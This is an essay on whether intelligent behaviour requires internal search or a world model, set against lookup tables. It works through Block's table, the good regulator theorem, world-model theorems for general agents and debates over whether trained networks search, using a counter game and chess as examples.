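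Block says in a footnote that the table is unintelligent because its processing is elementary. These examples suggest a different reason, that its replies are second-hand, but he argues that the same table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers involved.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that were right, the machine would not support psychologism. But the machine would then have to behave differently from a thinker, and Block designed it so that no difference would appear within the hour. A difference could appear afterwards, when the machine has no entries left, but it is hard to see why that should decide whether the machine was thinking before.

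Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT* ("GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table"), asks where the table came from. He is writing about consciousness, but the reasoning applies equally to thinking. Nearly all tables of this size contain nonsense. Even if each random reply had a 50% chance of being sensible, a table with 10^750 replies would have only a 1 in 2^(10^750) chance of being sensible throughout. So a table that produces good conversation needs an explanation.

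The most obvious way to make such a table is to start from a specification of a human brain and compute its response to every possible input. This involves a great deal of thinking while the table is being made. Yudkowsky compares the finished table to a mobile phone, which can talk about philosophy because there is a person at the other end. If somebody instead made every possible table and picked out a good one, the thinking happened during the selection. If a philosopher stipulates that someone drew a good table by luck, the philosopher has made the selection.

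The same inference applies to a competent table in the counter game, where good entries are evidence of an earlier search. It explains why talking sense is such good evidence of a thinker somewhere. But it doesn't make the table a thinker, and Yudkowsky doesn't say that it does. He grants that a table drawn by pure chance would not be conscious, because "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs." He and Block agree on what the table itself lacks.

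McDermott argues that a table written by people shouldn't count as a machine at all, because of how it was made. He starts with an actor who answers the judge live in the character of Aunt Bertha. The judge is plainly talking to the actor. He then replaces the actor with a huge team of actors who record replies to everything the judge might say next, so that the machine only has to play the right one. The judge is still talking to the actors, with a short delay. The team can work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually the full hour. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes so long that the judge is no longer talking to the actors, so he concludes that the finished table is only a recording of them.

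However, the steps differ in what the actors hear as well as in the length of the delay. Actors who work one remark ahead still hear what the judge has said so far, while those who record the whole hour in advance hear none of it. Block had already distinguished his machine from a two-way radio in this way, because nothing the judge says to the machine reaches the people who thought up its replies.

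### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott also argues that the table might really think. He assumes that a computer could model a person's mind, except perhaps for conscious experience. The model of Aunt Bertha runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its store of knowledge, typing a reply and waiting for the next remark.

A compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, often rearranges a program to make it faster without changing what it does. McDermott applies this kind of rearrangement on an impossible scale. The compiler adds a separate branch for every remark the judge could make. Within a branch the remark is fixed, so the compiler can do all the model's calculations in advance and leave only the reply. It then does the same for every possible second remark, and so on to the end of the hour-long conversation. The result is Block's table, a gigantic list of instructions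 of the form "if the judge has said this, type that", with no store of knowledge left.

The program's behaviour never changes along the way, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had.

The compiler can do the same thing to the search in the counter game. It makes 21 branches, one for each pile size. In the branch for five counters, it runs the search, stores the answer "take one" and deletes the search. After doing this for all 21 branches, it has produced the lookup table. Halfway through, the program looks up its move at some pile sizes and searches at others.

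So the change is gradual, but for each pile size there is a definite step at which the compiler takes over comparing the moves and the program stops comparing them during the game. This is amortisation, carried out one input at a time. A man who loses his hairs one by one ends up bald, though no single loss makes him bald. Likewise, no single step turns the searching program into a table, but it doesn't follow that the finished table searches.

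McDermott could reply that thinking may not be like searching, and that it might still occur even if every comparison was made earlier. His argument does make it harder to rely on the simple picture of a clerk looking things up. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott answers that this treats one part of the computer, the lookup routine, as the person, when the whole table should be compared with a person.

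He also points out that a drawing of the tree doesn't specify what kind of machine follows it. The tree has about 10^18,350 places, but a number large enough to label any one of them takes only about 60,000 bits. A computer could therefore keep track of its place with less than 8 kilobytes of memory, and it might get from one place to the next by reasoning about what the judge had said. The tree describes a policy, while Block's claim concerns one procedure for following it, the one that stores every branch. This point therefore doesn't refute Block, but it does show that following an enormous tree is no evidence that a machine is stupid.

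### How long a table has to be

If tables differ from other procedures in size, we should be able to say how small a program has to be before it can't be a table. Harwood (2025) works this out in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. In Harwood's setup, an observer can't see inside a program but can enter inputs and record the outputs. The observer also knows the program's *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down. Harwood calls the program a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and its output, and answers by searching through the list. The entries may be encoded if another part of the program can decode them.

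A table of *n* pairs has 2*n* entries. Suppose that they are all different, so that each needs its own codeword, a string of zeros and ones. The codewords sit end to end, and the program must be able to tell where each one stops. This is possible only if their lengths *l₁*, *l₂* and so on satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

`2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1`

The inequality works like a budget. A one-bit codeword uses half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and a three-bit codeword an eighth, so making one codeword shorter forces others to be longer. For example, four two-bit codewords use the whole budget and take 8 bits in total. Codewords of one, two, three and three bits also do, but take 9 bits.

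When every entry occurs once, equal shares are cheapest. Each entry gets 1/(2*n*) of the budget, which pays for a codeword of log₂(2*n*) bits. The whole table therefore needs at least

`2n × log₂(2n) bits`

For 71 pairs the minimum is 142 × 7.15, or about 1,015 bits, so a 1,000-bit program that gives the right output for 71 such inputs cannot be a table of this kind. With 70 pairs the minimum is 998 bits, and the observer couldn't rule out a table. A real table would be longer, because the calculation leaves out the parts of the program that search and decode. In Harwood's example the program is a million bits long, and the observer needs about 31,500 inputs.

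Entries that repeat can have shorter codewords. If an entry occurs *k* times among the 2*n* entries, its codeword needs log₂(2*n*/*k*) bits. In the counter game the only outputs are one, two and three, so they repeat often. The table's minimum length is about 152 bits for 21 pile sizes and about 62,000 bits for 4,000. The remainder rule stays the same length however large the pile is.

The bound is useful only if we know the program's length, which nobody knows for an animal or a person. It also rules out only a lookup table. A program too short to be a table might be a formula, a search or a mixture, and it might compute a different function that happens to agree on the inputs tested. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has conjectured that good behaviour implies that a system is built like an agent, but whether this is true is a much harder question.

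The bound also has a gap, because it applies only to tables that store their inputs, and programmers often leave the inputs out. If the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, a program can store the outputs in order and go straight to the thirteenth when the input is 13. If each output has its own codeword, 71 different outputs need only about 437 bits, which fit into a program of 1,000 bits. To rule out this kind of table as well, the observer would need 141 inputs with 141 different outputs.

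A commenter on Harwood's post raised a related problem. A program might first reduce its input to something shorter, such as a remainder, and then look that up in a table. Many inputs would share one row, so the program would answer inputs nobody had stored. The commenter suggested counting the different outputs instead of the inputs. Harwood agreed that this count is the real limit for anyone who wants to rule out a table in any part of the program.

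### Rows in a table

Another commenter thought the distinction somewhat arbitrary. Harwood lets a table use codes and decoders, which are themselves computations, so the commenter saw a spectrum between looking up an answer and working it out. Harwood accepted that programs vary in length and that some are hybrids. But he said that a table has a distinctive structure, because one can point to the row that holds each input and its output, while a program that calculates the answer has no such rows.

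In the counter game, changing the column for 13 counters changes the player's move with 13 counters and leaves its play with every other pile the same. The remainder rule has no part that concerns only 13, and changing its "four" to "five" changes the player's moves for most pile sizes. So an experimenter could test whether a program has rows by altering it, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone prefers to describe the program.

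Rows can also be partly present. A table might store only the change from each output to the next. To find the move for 13 counters, the player would have to add up all the changes up to that point, and altering one entry would affect every later output. If the programmer noticed that the outputs repeat in the order one, two, three, one, the table could shrink further, to those four numbers and an instruction to repeat them. That program would have the same policy as the remainder rule. A third commenter had this kind of compression in mind when saying that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood's rows therefore identify a plain table reliably, but they don't mark a point where compression becomes calculation.

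Harwood told this commenter that the difference matters because it affects what a system will do in new situations. A system that calculates its answers and one that looks them up may do equally well on everything they meet in training, but they will differ on inputs that the table doesn't contain. He had people and language models in mind, since neither could store a response to every possible input. If a table did cover every possible input, he said, little distinction would remain. Block's machine is such a table until the hour ends. Harwood cares about structure because it predicts behaviour, so his reasoning doesn't support Block's claim that structure matters even when behaviour is the same.

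The criterion also leaves out the distinction between reacting and working things out. The commenter who saw a spectrum had asked about a program that can check whether an answer is right but can find one only by trying every possibility. Harwood replied that such a program must already have calculated the answer to check it. The commenter explained that this needn't be so, since someone who doesn't know how to solve an equation can still try numbers until one fits. Neither the commenter's program nor the remainder rule has rows, so Harwood's test classifies them together, even though only the program searches at run time.

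## Whether competent behaviour requires a model or a planner

A lookup table can match any behaviour of limited length, so good behaviour alone can't prove that a system works things out. It might prove this under further conditions, for example if the system copes with many kinds of situation and is too small to contain such a table. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will reach the goal. A system built this way is a standard cognitive engine.

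Garrabrant didn't think a giant lookup table was a direct counterexample, because finding a good table might take an agent. His longer conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in the history that produced the program, or in the process that brought it to somebody's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables would behave like an agent, but somebody would have to pick it out. Allowing for history, as Yudkowsky did with the talking table, makes the conjecture more plausible but less informative about the program now running.

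Garrabrant also saw that the conjecture could become trivial. If "agent-like behaviour" means behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce, the conjecture is true by definition. One respondent counted an action as agent-like if it makes some consequence, specified in advance, more likely than it would be by chance. This includes the behaviour of bacteria. A bacterium needs information about its surroundings and the effects of its actions, and has to act on it, but evolution can build all of this in. The respondent thought this definition made the conjecture almost trivial, and doubted that "architecture" was the right word for these ingredients.

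### What a theorem would have to specify

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair describes the form a theorem might take. His working definition of an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values that selects the preferred outcome. He then filters a large class of "policies", which in his usage are procedures with internal states:

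1. Run every policy in every environment of some class for *t* time steps.
2. Discard every policy whose performance falls short of the ideal by more than ε.
3. Discard every policy whose description length is more than ℓ bits.

The hope is to find a function *f* such that every remaining policy π satisfies

`agent structure of π ≥ f(t, ε, ℓ)`

An ideal agent would be at the top of this scale of structure and a lookup table probably at the bottom. The guaranteed minimum should rise as the runs get longer, the permitted shortfall gets smaller and the cap on length gets tighter. Someone could then use a neural network's size, running time and performance to calculate how much agent structure it must have.

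The cap on length is meant to exclude lookup tables, which grow exponentially with the length of the runs. But a very tight cap would exclude everything that performs well, so Altair sets the cap no lower than the length of an ideal agent.

Most of the terms in this scheme have no definition yet. Altair hasn't settled on a class of environments or a measure of performance, and he doesn't say how to measure a policy's description length or its degree of agent structure. He says the result isn't a conjecture yet, because a conjecture has to be definite enough to be true or false. He also allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and would find a proof of that equally exciting.

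If the environments are all mazes without loops, following the left wall always succeeds, so Altair concludes that the class of environments has to be diverse. But adding more environments of the same kind may not help. In the counter game, the remainder rule plays perfectly at every pile size and is shorter than the search, so any cap on length that allows the search also allows the rule. Only a different kind of task, such as a new goal or a new game, would exclude the rule.

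Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of possible states must contain a world model and a search process. In the comments, Alex Flint suggested some counterexamples. A pathogen can steer a whole population towards coughing, and a computer with no model or planning routine can use a stored exploit to take over other computers. Adam Jermyn replied that neither does this robustly, because people develop immunity and programmers patch the flaw. Wentworth said he had meant to include robustness as a condition.

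In Flint's other example, which is harder to dismiss, a central computer sends out simple robots every day and bases the next day's robots on the ones that collected the most of some resource. Any world model or planning process in this system is hard to locate. Someone could speed the system up by training a program to predict how well each robot design will do, and searching for the designs with the best predictions. The new system would do the same job, but with an obvious model and an obvious search. Flint suspects that an explicit model with a search over it is only one way of organising information to act.

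### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best-known theorem on this question in their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". They define a regulator as something that responds to the state of a system in order to make some outcome as predictable as possible.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state of the system, and the different responses lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. So an optimal regulator never produces two outcomes from the same state. If it also avoids unnecessary randomness, it gives exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, because the state of the system determines its response.

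This is a very weak sense of "model". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the state of the system directly, so a regulator that only copied what it saw would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the regulator's response could even be the same in every state. For example, if closing a valve stops the flow at any pressure, the best regulator might keep the valve closed. By Conant and Ashby's definition, it would be a model of the pressure even though it ignores the pressure.

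Wentworth's essay repairs the theorem by splitting the regulator's information into two rounds. The regulator receives some data, keeps a summary, and only then learns which of many decisions it has to make. For example, someone might read a weather report in the morning and find out in the evening which bet on tomorrow's weather they must take. Suppose they always bet optimally and remember as little as possible, and that any two reports implying different probabilities for tomorrow's weather call for different choices on at least one possible bet. Wentworth proves that the summary must then match those probabilities exactly and contain nothing else from the report.

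The summary is a model in a more meaningful sense, but the result depends on all of these conditions. Without the variety of bets, the person could forget differences that never affect a choice. If they had no need to save memory, they could keep the whole report and never turn it into probabilities. Even when all the conditions hold, they might choose by looking up the summary and the bet in a table, because the theorem requires them to remember probabilities but not to compare bets when choosing.

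### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

More recent theorems concern the information an observer could extract from an agent's behaviour. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved one in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). It covers interventions in the process that generates an agent's data, such as changing how one variable depends on another. If the agent's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible performance, stays low across enough of these interventions, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process, however it was built or trained. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

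Richens, Abel and colleagues fix the environment and vary the goal instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent receives a goal made of steps such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state next". A goal can also offer alternatives, joined by "or". Its *depth* is the number of steps in its longest alternative. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must satisfy

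`P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)`

where δ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can then estimate *p* with an error of at most

`√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )`

For a probability *p* of 0.5 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have to manage goals of depth 451 to guarantee the accuracy that an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 guarantees at depth 51. So even a rather unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because when *p* is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the error at depth 51 can be about 0.021, twice the probability, so the agent's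 model of them may be very inaccurate.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes and closes again afterwards. An experimenter gives a robot the goal of pushing it 20 times, and the robot's first action commits it either to "at most *k* openings" or to "more than *k*". When *k* is 5, a competent robot chooses "more than *k*", which is 58 per cent likely to be right. When *k* is 6, it switches to "at most *k*", which is 61 per cent likely to be right. The experimenter can infer from the switch that the door opens roughly six times in 20.

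With a maximum failure rate of one half, the robot could choose wrongly at 5 or 6, where the alternatives are nearly equal, but not at 4 or 7, where the better alternative is about three times as likely as the other. The error falls with depth because more pushes give a more precise estimate.

The theorem doesn't apply to *myopic* agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal whatever the value of a particular transition probability, so its policy puts no useful limits on that value. To open the door on the next step, for instance, the agent needs to know only that pushing is more likely to work than pulling, not whether pushing works 30 per cent of the time or 90.

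The theorem also requires a minimum level of success at every goal up to a given depth, which few real agents would achieve. To test how much this requirement matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. But the average error of the recovered model was low, and it fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

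Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose an environment includes the air pressure and the reading on a barometer. An agent that knew how the two change together from one moment to the next could plan for any goal without knowing that the pressure causes the reading. But if someone tampered with the barometer, this agent could make serious mistakes.

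### Weaker assumptions

Several theorems from 2026 remove some of these restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that act partly at random. For these agents, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at each either-or choice would do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover a model, at least from agents that don't randomise.

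Cifuentes extends the result to agents that can't see which state they are in, and it holds even if every state looks the same. In his proof, the best agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, since with no time limit it will eventually reach the right state. The agent might achieve the goal without ever knowing that it had. Cifuentes thinks the theorem could fail if slow success were worth less than fast success. It also fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing can then be optimal while knowing nothing about the world.

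Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low average regret instead of success at every goal. He reduces prediction to bets. If one side of a bet wins 75 per cent of the time, an agent that takes the wrong side with probability *w* has a regret of two-thirds of *w*. An agent whose average regret on such bets is at most 5 per cent therefore takes the wrong side at most 7.5 per cent of the time. Close bets are less informative because taking the wrong side adds little regret. Bets against an even chance also show only which outcome the agent's behaviour favours. To recover the probability itself, an experimenter has to offer the same bet at many different odds.

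Nayebi uses this to prove that some agents need memory. Suppose an agent can reach one of two identical-looking rooms by turning left and the other by turning right. A certain bet wins 75 per cent of the time in one room and loses 75 per cent of the time in the other. If the agent's memory doesn't separate the two histories, it must bet the same way in both rooms, so its average regret is at least one-third. To achieve lower regret, it must remember which way it turned. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* addresses a similar question about agents that have to work out from experience which of several environments they are in. Whatever these agents know about the dynamics of their current environment must be in their memory.

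But an agent needs to represent a distinction only if the tasks test it. If the same side of every bet nearly always won, an agent could do well by always choosing that side, which is the old weakness of the good regulator theorem. Nayebi also derives a form of "informational modularity" from tasks that fall into separate groups, meaning that the memory must preserve the distinctions relevant to each group. It needn't store them in separate parts, so the result doesn't establish the kind of modules Altair has in mind.

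Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer learns from an agent with only one goal. The agent's policy gives one action for each of *n* states, chosen from *m* possible actions, and is the best policy for some reward. If the observer starts out regarding every possible environment as equally likely, learning the policy provides exactly

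`n × log₂(m) bits`

of information about the environment. The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment in which one policy is best into an environment in which another is best. Each of the *m* to the power *n* possible policies is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and learning which one is best narrows the possibilities to that share.

With 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent with a single goal can thus be optimal with only a small part of a world model. Writing the policy down as a table takes the same number of bits. Every bit of that table carries information about the environment, although the table makes no predictions.

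### From a model to a search

The theorems about recovering a model concern policies, so they apply to any procedure that computes the policy. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, two lookup tables could meet the requirements. The first would store answers to the roughly 100,000 either-or choices an experimenter needs to estimate every transition probability from 50 attempts each. At one bit per answer, it would take up about 12 kilobytes. The second, with 400 entries, would give the next move from any state towards any other. A machine using these tables would look up its first action, travel to the relevant state and keep trying the relevant action. An observer could recover a good model of the environment from the machine's choices, although it never predicts an outcome or compares two plans.

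A system contains a model in the weak sense if an observer can extract the model from what the system does, and in the strong sense if the system itself uses the model to predict what its actions will do. The theorem of Richens and colleagues establishes only that an agent contains a model in the weak sense, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about how an agent implements its model.

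This affects what the theorem implies for an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could emerge without explicit representations, because "the world is its own best model". Richens and colleagues reply that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are right that a general agent must acquire the information in a model. But a critic of explicit representations could accept this and still deny that the agent needs a separate component that makes predictions.

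As with the table for the counter game, a person or training process had to work out the 100,000 choices before filling in the table. But a table would be hopeless for an agent that could pursue every goal of a given depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Such an agent would have to calculate its answers, but the theorems don't determine whether it would do so by comparing plans or by using a formula.

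Even an agent that does plan might lack the separate parts in Altair's definition. Flint describes an algorithm that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples possible models of the world. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to models that score higher. The plan should eventually become the one that an agent with an explicit set of beliefs would have chosen, but the computer never stores those beliefs. Flint admits that this would generally take more computation, and says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. His algorithm is still a cognitive engine, because it uses models and an objective to work out what to do, but it shows that the parts of such an engine may be impossible to tell apart.

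### Whether short programs search

The main argument for expecting a search at run time is that a procedure that searches can be much shorter than the policy it computes, because it stores a way of finding good actions rather than the actions themselves. This matters because, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, some tasks require a very complex policy, while training tends to favour simple procedures. A procedure that searches can also discover important features of its surroundings as it runs, so training doesn't have to supply them in advance.

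Chess suits this argument. Its rules fit on a few pages, and a program that searched every line of play to the end would need little else to play perfectly. A table would need an entry for every position, and nobody knows a short formula for good moves. But in the counter game, the shortest good procedure is a formula, the remainder rule. Pressure towards short programs therefore counts against large tables in general, but it favours search over a formula only when no short formula exists.

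A full search of chess would also never finish. Practical programs use stored judgements to stop searching early, which makes them faster but longer, and the compression argument counts only the added length, not the gain in speed.

Ivan Vendrov denies that gradient descent selects for inner search or favours programs with a short description. Evolution and human programmers may select for search, but he expects gradient descent to produce something closer to a thermostat than to an exhaustive search. Other critics add that a network with a fixed number of layers has only a fixed number of steps to produce each output, so it can't loop until it finds a good answer unless its outputs or internal state feed back into it.

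Wentworth had given a reason to think that training does favour compact procedures. If a procedure uses only a few of a network's parameters, the rest can take almost any value, so many settings of the network implement that procedure and training is more likely to arrive at one of them. A sceptic replied that the settings training finds most easily may correspond to varied bundles of heuristics that score about equally well, rather than to short programs. One participant who found the compression argument intuitive said he knew of no explicit evidence that a search with a simple objective is simpler, for a network, than a bundle of heuristics.

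Vendrov accepts that a network could carry out a few steps of search within a single pass. But if it took five steps of gradient descent in a space with a billion dimensions, he wouldn't call it very search-like, because whatever process chose the starting point and the direction of the steps would have done most of the optimisation. This procedure is semi-amortised in Amos's sense, and Vendrov's judgement depends on how much of the optimisation happens at run time.

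In a related exchange, Wentworth suggested avoiding the word "search". He expects training on varied problems to produce a compact routine that takes a goal and works out how to reach it. The routine might store solutions to common subproblems and use shortcuts specific to its environment. His opponent had argued that constant searching wastes time that stored results would save, and that people don't search in every situation. After Wentworth allowed for stored results and shortcuts, his opponent asked whether they disagreed at all.

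They may still disagree about whether one routine serves many goals or each situation triggers its own response. The answer probably depends on the training. A commenter who largely agreed with Wentworth expected search to emerge only from training on a huge variety of tasks, because a network trained for a single goal gains nothing from being able to accept others. The theorems about world models also depend on the variety of goals. An agent with one reward needs only a few bits of information about its environment, while an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals must encode most of how its environment works.

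## The argument that the difference is a matter of degree

Between the lookup table for the counter game and the full search there are many procedures that do some of both. A player might look two moves ahead and then trust a remembered judgement, or search a position once and keep the answer. Cases like these support an argument against dividing procedures into those that react and those that work things out:

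1. A series of small changes leads from a reactive procedure to a full search.
2. No single change in the series turns one kind of procedure into the other.
3. So there is no sharp line between them.

The argument has to be about procedures, because players anywhere along the series can make exactly the same moves.

### From a stored move to a full search

Most game programs look a limited number of moves ahead (the *search depth*) and then use a stored estimate of how good the resulting position is. A better estimate allows a shallower search, so a programmer can replace search with stored estimates a little at a time.

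In the counter game, the estimate can be a list that marks pile sizes as won or lost for the player to move. Where the list has no entry, the player treats the position as even. Starting from 21 counters with an empty list, a player has to look ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, to see that taking two or three loses and that taking one is therefore best. A longer list makes this easier:

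| The list covers piles up to | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to look ahead from 21 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lines of play to examine | 44,018 | 6,517 | 729 | 81 | 9 | 3 |

In the last column, the player tries each of the three moves and looks up the verdict on the pile that move leaves. The series is complete when the player stores "take one" next to 21 and no longer needs to try any moves, which makes the procedure the lookup table. Neighbouring columns differ by only four entries in a list and one or two moves of lookahead, so it would be odd to say that the player works things out with eight entries but only reacts with twelve.

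A program can also move along the series without anyone changing its code. The plain search reaches the same pile sizes repeatedly, since taking one and then two leaves the same pile as taking two and then one. If the program stores the result for each pile the first time it reaches it, it needs 21 stored positions and examines 60 moves instead of 223,317 lines of play. After its first search from 21, it can look up every later result, so it hardly searches again.

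A player with a complete and correct list could still look ten moves ahead, but the result would always agree with looking one move ahead. So how much a system searches can differ from how much the search contributes to its choices. As a chess program's estimates improve, it may run the same search as before while the search contributes less to its choice of moves.

### A search without a loop

One might try to draw the line at repetition, since a search program usually runs the same steps over and over, while a reactive one runs straight through. But a programmer can *unroll* any search that has a fixed limit, by writing out the repeated steps one after another. In the counter game, let W(*n*) be 1 if a pile of *n* is won for the player to move and 0 if it is lost. A pile is lost only if every move from it leaves the opponent a won pile, so

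`W(n) = 1 − W(n−1) × W(n−2) × W(n−3)`

with fewer factors for piles of one and two. W(0) is 0, because a player who faces an empty pile has just lost. An engineer could build 21 small units that each do this calculation, and connect each unit to the ones before it. A signal that passed through the row once would classify every pile, with no loop anywhere. Setting W(0) to 1 would change the goal, so that taking the last counter loses, and the same row of units would then correctly mark 1, 5, 9 and so on as lost.

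In *Universal Planning*, a critique of a method in robotics, Ginsberg makes the general point that a computer running a planning program is itself "a collection of gates that have been wired together". A *gate* turns two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Unrolling therefore weakens the objection that a neural network with a fixed number of layers can't search, because the number of layers only limits how deep a search can go.

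However, unrolling doesn't make a search any more like a reaction. Each of the 21 units still combines the values of up to three options, and an engineer could identify the unit that does it. The circuit becomes reactive only if somebody notices that its outputs never change while W(0) stays at 0, and replaces the units with stored answers. Unrolling can also require a huge circuit. The counter game's circuit is small because different lines of play share the same 21 piles. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position, an unrolled search six moves deep, with nothing shared between lines of play, would need about 729 million copies of the unit that judges a final position.

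### From one option to two

If the series contains a break, it is most likely between comparing no options and comparing two, since there is no halfway step between them. A common kind of agent in reinforcement learning is a test case for this idea. It stores a score for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest score. In the counter game, it would need 60 scores. With five counters left, it might read a score of 1 for taking one counter and 0 for taking two or three, and so take one.

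This agent generates several actions, evaluates them and selects one, so it fits the wording of the definition of run-time search. Yet it never predicts where a move leads. If the rules change so that taking the last counter loses, it fails at the same 15 pile sizes as the lookup table. A programmer could also delete the scores and store only the best action for each pile size, which would remove the comparison without changing any move. Many neural networks finish by scoring each possible output and choosing the highest, so nearly all of them would count as searching if this were enough.

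The comparison has some use when the rules change. If a new rule forbids taking one counter from a pile of six or more, an agent with scores can fall back on its second choice, which a table of single moves doesn't have. But more seems to depend on where the scores come from. A player who looks one move ahead predicts the next pile by subtraction and then consults the list. If the list comes from the original game, this player still goes wrong when the goal changes.

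A deeper search does better with the same outdated list. A search that looks *d* moves ahead always plays the new game correctly with *d* counters or fewer, because every line of play then reaches the end of the game, where the new rule decides the result. With larger piles, the old estimates can still lead to wrong moves. So a system can partly adapt to a new goal, and how far it adapts depends on its search depth.

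In other tasks, the first comparison makes a large difference. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a string of characters so thoroughly that nobody knows how to predict the result except by computing it. Suppose a game starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and the hash of the result becomes the new string. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, starts with a 1, which happens for about half of the 1,024 possible sequences of letters. A player who tries no sequences in advance wins half the time. One who computes two sequences and picks a winning one if possible wins about three-quarters of the time, and computing ten raises the success rate to 99.9 per cent. To do as well, a reactive player would need a table with a row for every starting string, or a shortcut that nobody has found. The first comparison improves the success rate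 more than any later one, although the benefit still grows gradually with the number of sequences.

### Storage against computation

Chess programs show the same series on a larger scale. Programmers have built complete tables for the end of the game by working backwards from checkmate, much as Ferguson derived the rule for the counter game. A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and the widely used Syzygy tables cover positions with up to seven, counting the kings. The tables for up to five pieces take about one gigabyte, those for six about 150 gigabytes, and those for seven about 17 terabytes. Each extra piece multiplies the storage by more than a hundred.

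A chess engine handles all the other positions with far less storage and far more computation. Neither method is always better. One position with seven pieces is a forced win that takes more than 500 moves, far more than an engine can look ahead, but a table gives the right move at once. Many engines use both methods. They search from the current position, and when a line of play gets down to seven pieces, they look up the result in the table and stop searching that line. These engines also fit the depth series, with an estimate that is exact for positions in the table and rough for the rest.

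In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a tradeoff between *preparation*, which is what a system has stored, and *deliberation*, which is the work it does when it makes a choice. He drew curves connecting the combinations of the two that give equal performance. A system can move along a curve by storing more and searching less. Human experts rely more on preparation, and the chess machines of the time relied more on deliberation, but both use some of each. Programmers make the same tradeoff in ordinary software when they *cache* a result, or store it for reuse. Lenat calls caching "intelligent redundancy" in *Cognitive Economy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

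Newell's curves suggest that systems vary continuously, but along two axes, storage and search. A system can improve by adding both, so having more of one doesn't mean having less of the other.

### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, robotics researchers argued about how far an agent could rely on preparation alone. An ordinary plan is a sequence of steps from one starting state to one final state, and it may fail if anything unexpected happens on the way. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a plan that specifies only the goal and a reaction to each situation the planner anticipates. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around knocking them over. The robot doesn't have to plan again after each accident, because its *universal plan* already specifies what to do next.

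Ginsberg objected that such a plan would usually be too big to store. A robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors can face 2 to the power *n* situations. He compared the number of possible universal plans with the number of circuits that can be built from a given number of gates. There are far more plans than small circuits, so most plans need a large circuit, and its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of situations. If the robot has 20 sensors and only has to decide whether to act, his formulas imply that a typical plan needs at least 31,000 gates. With 40 sensors, it needs about 15 billion.

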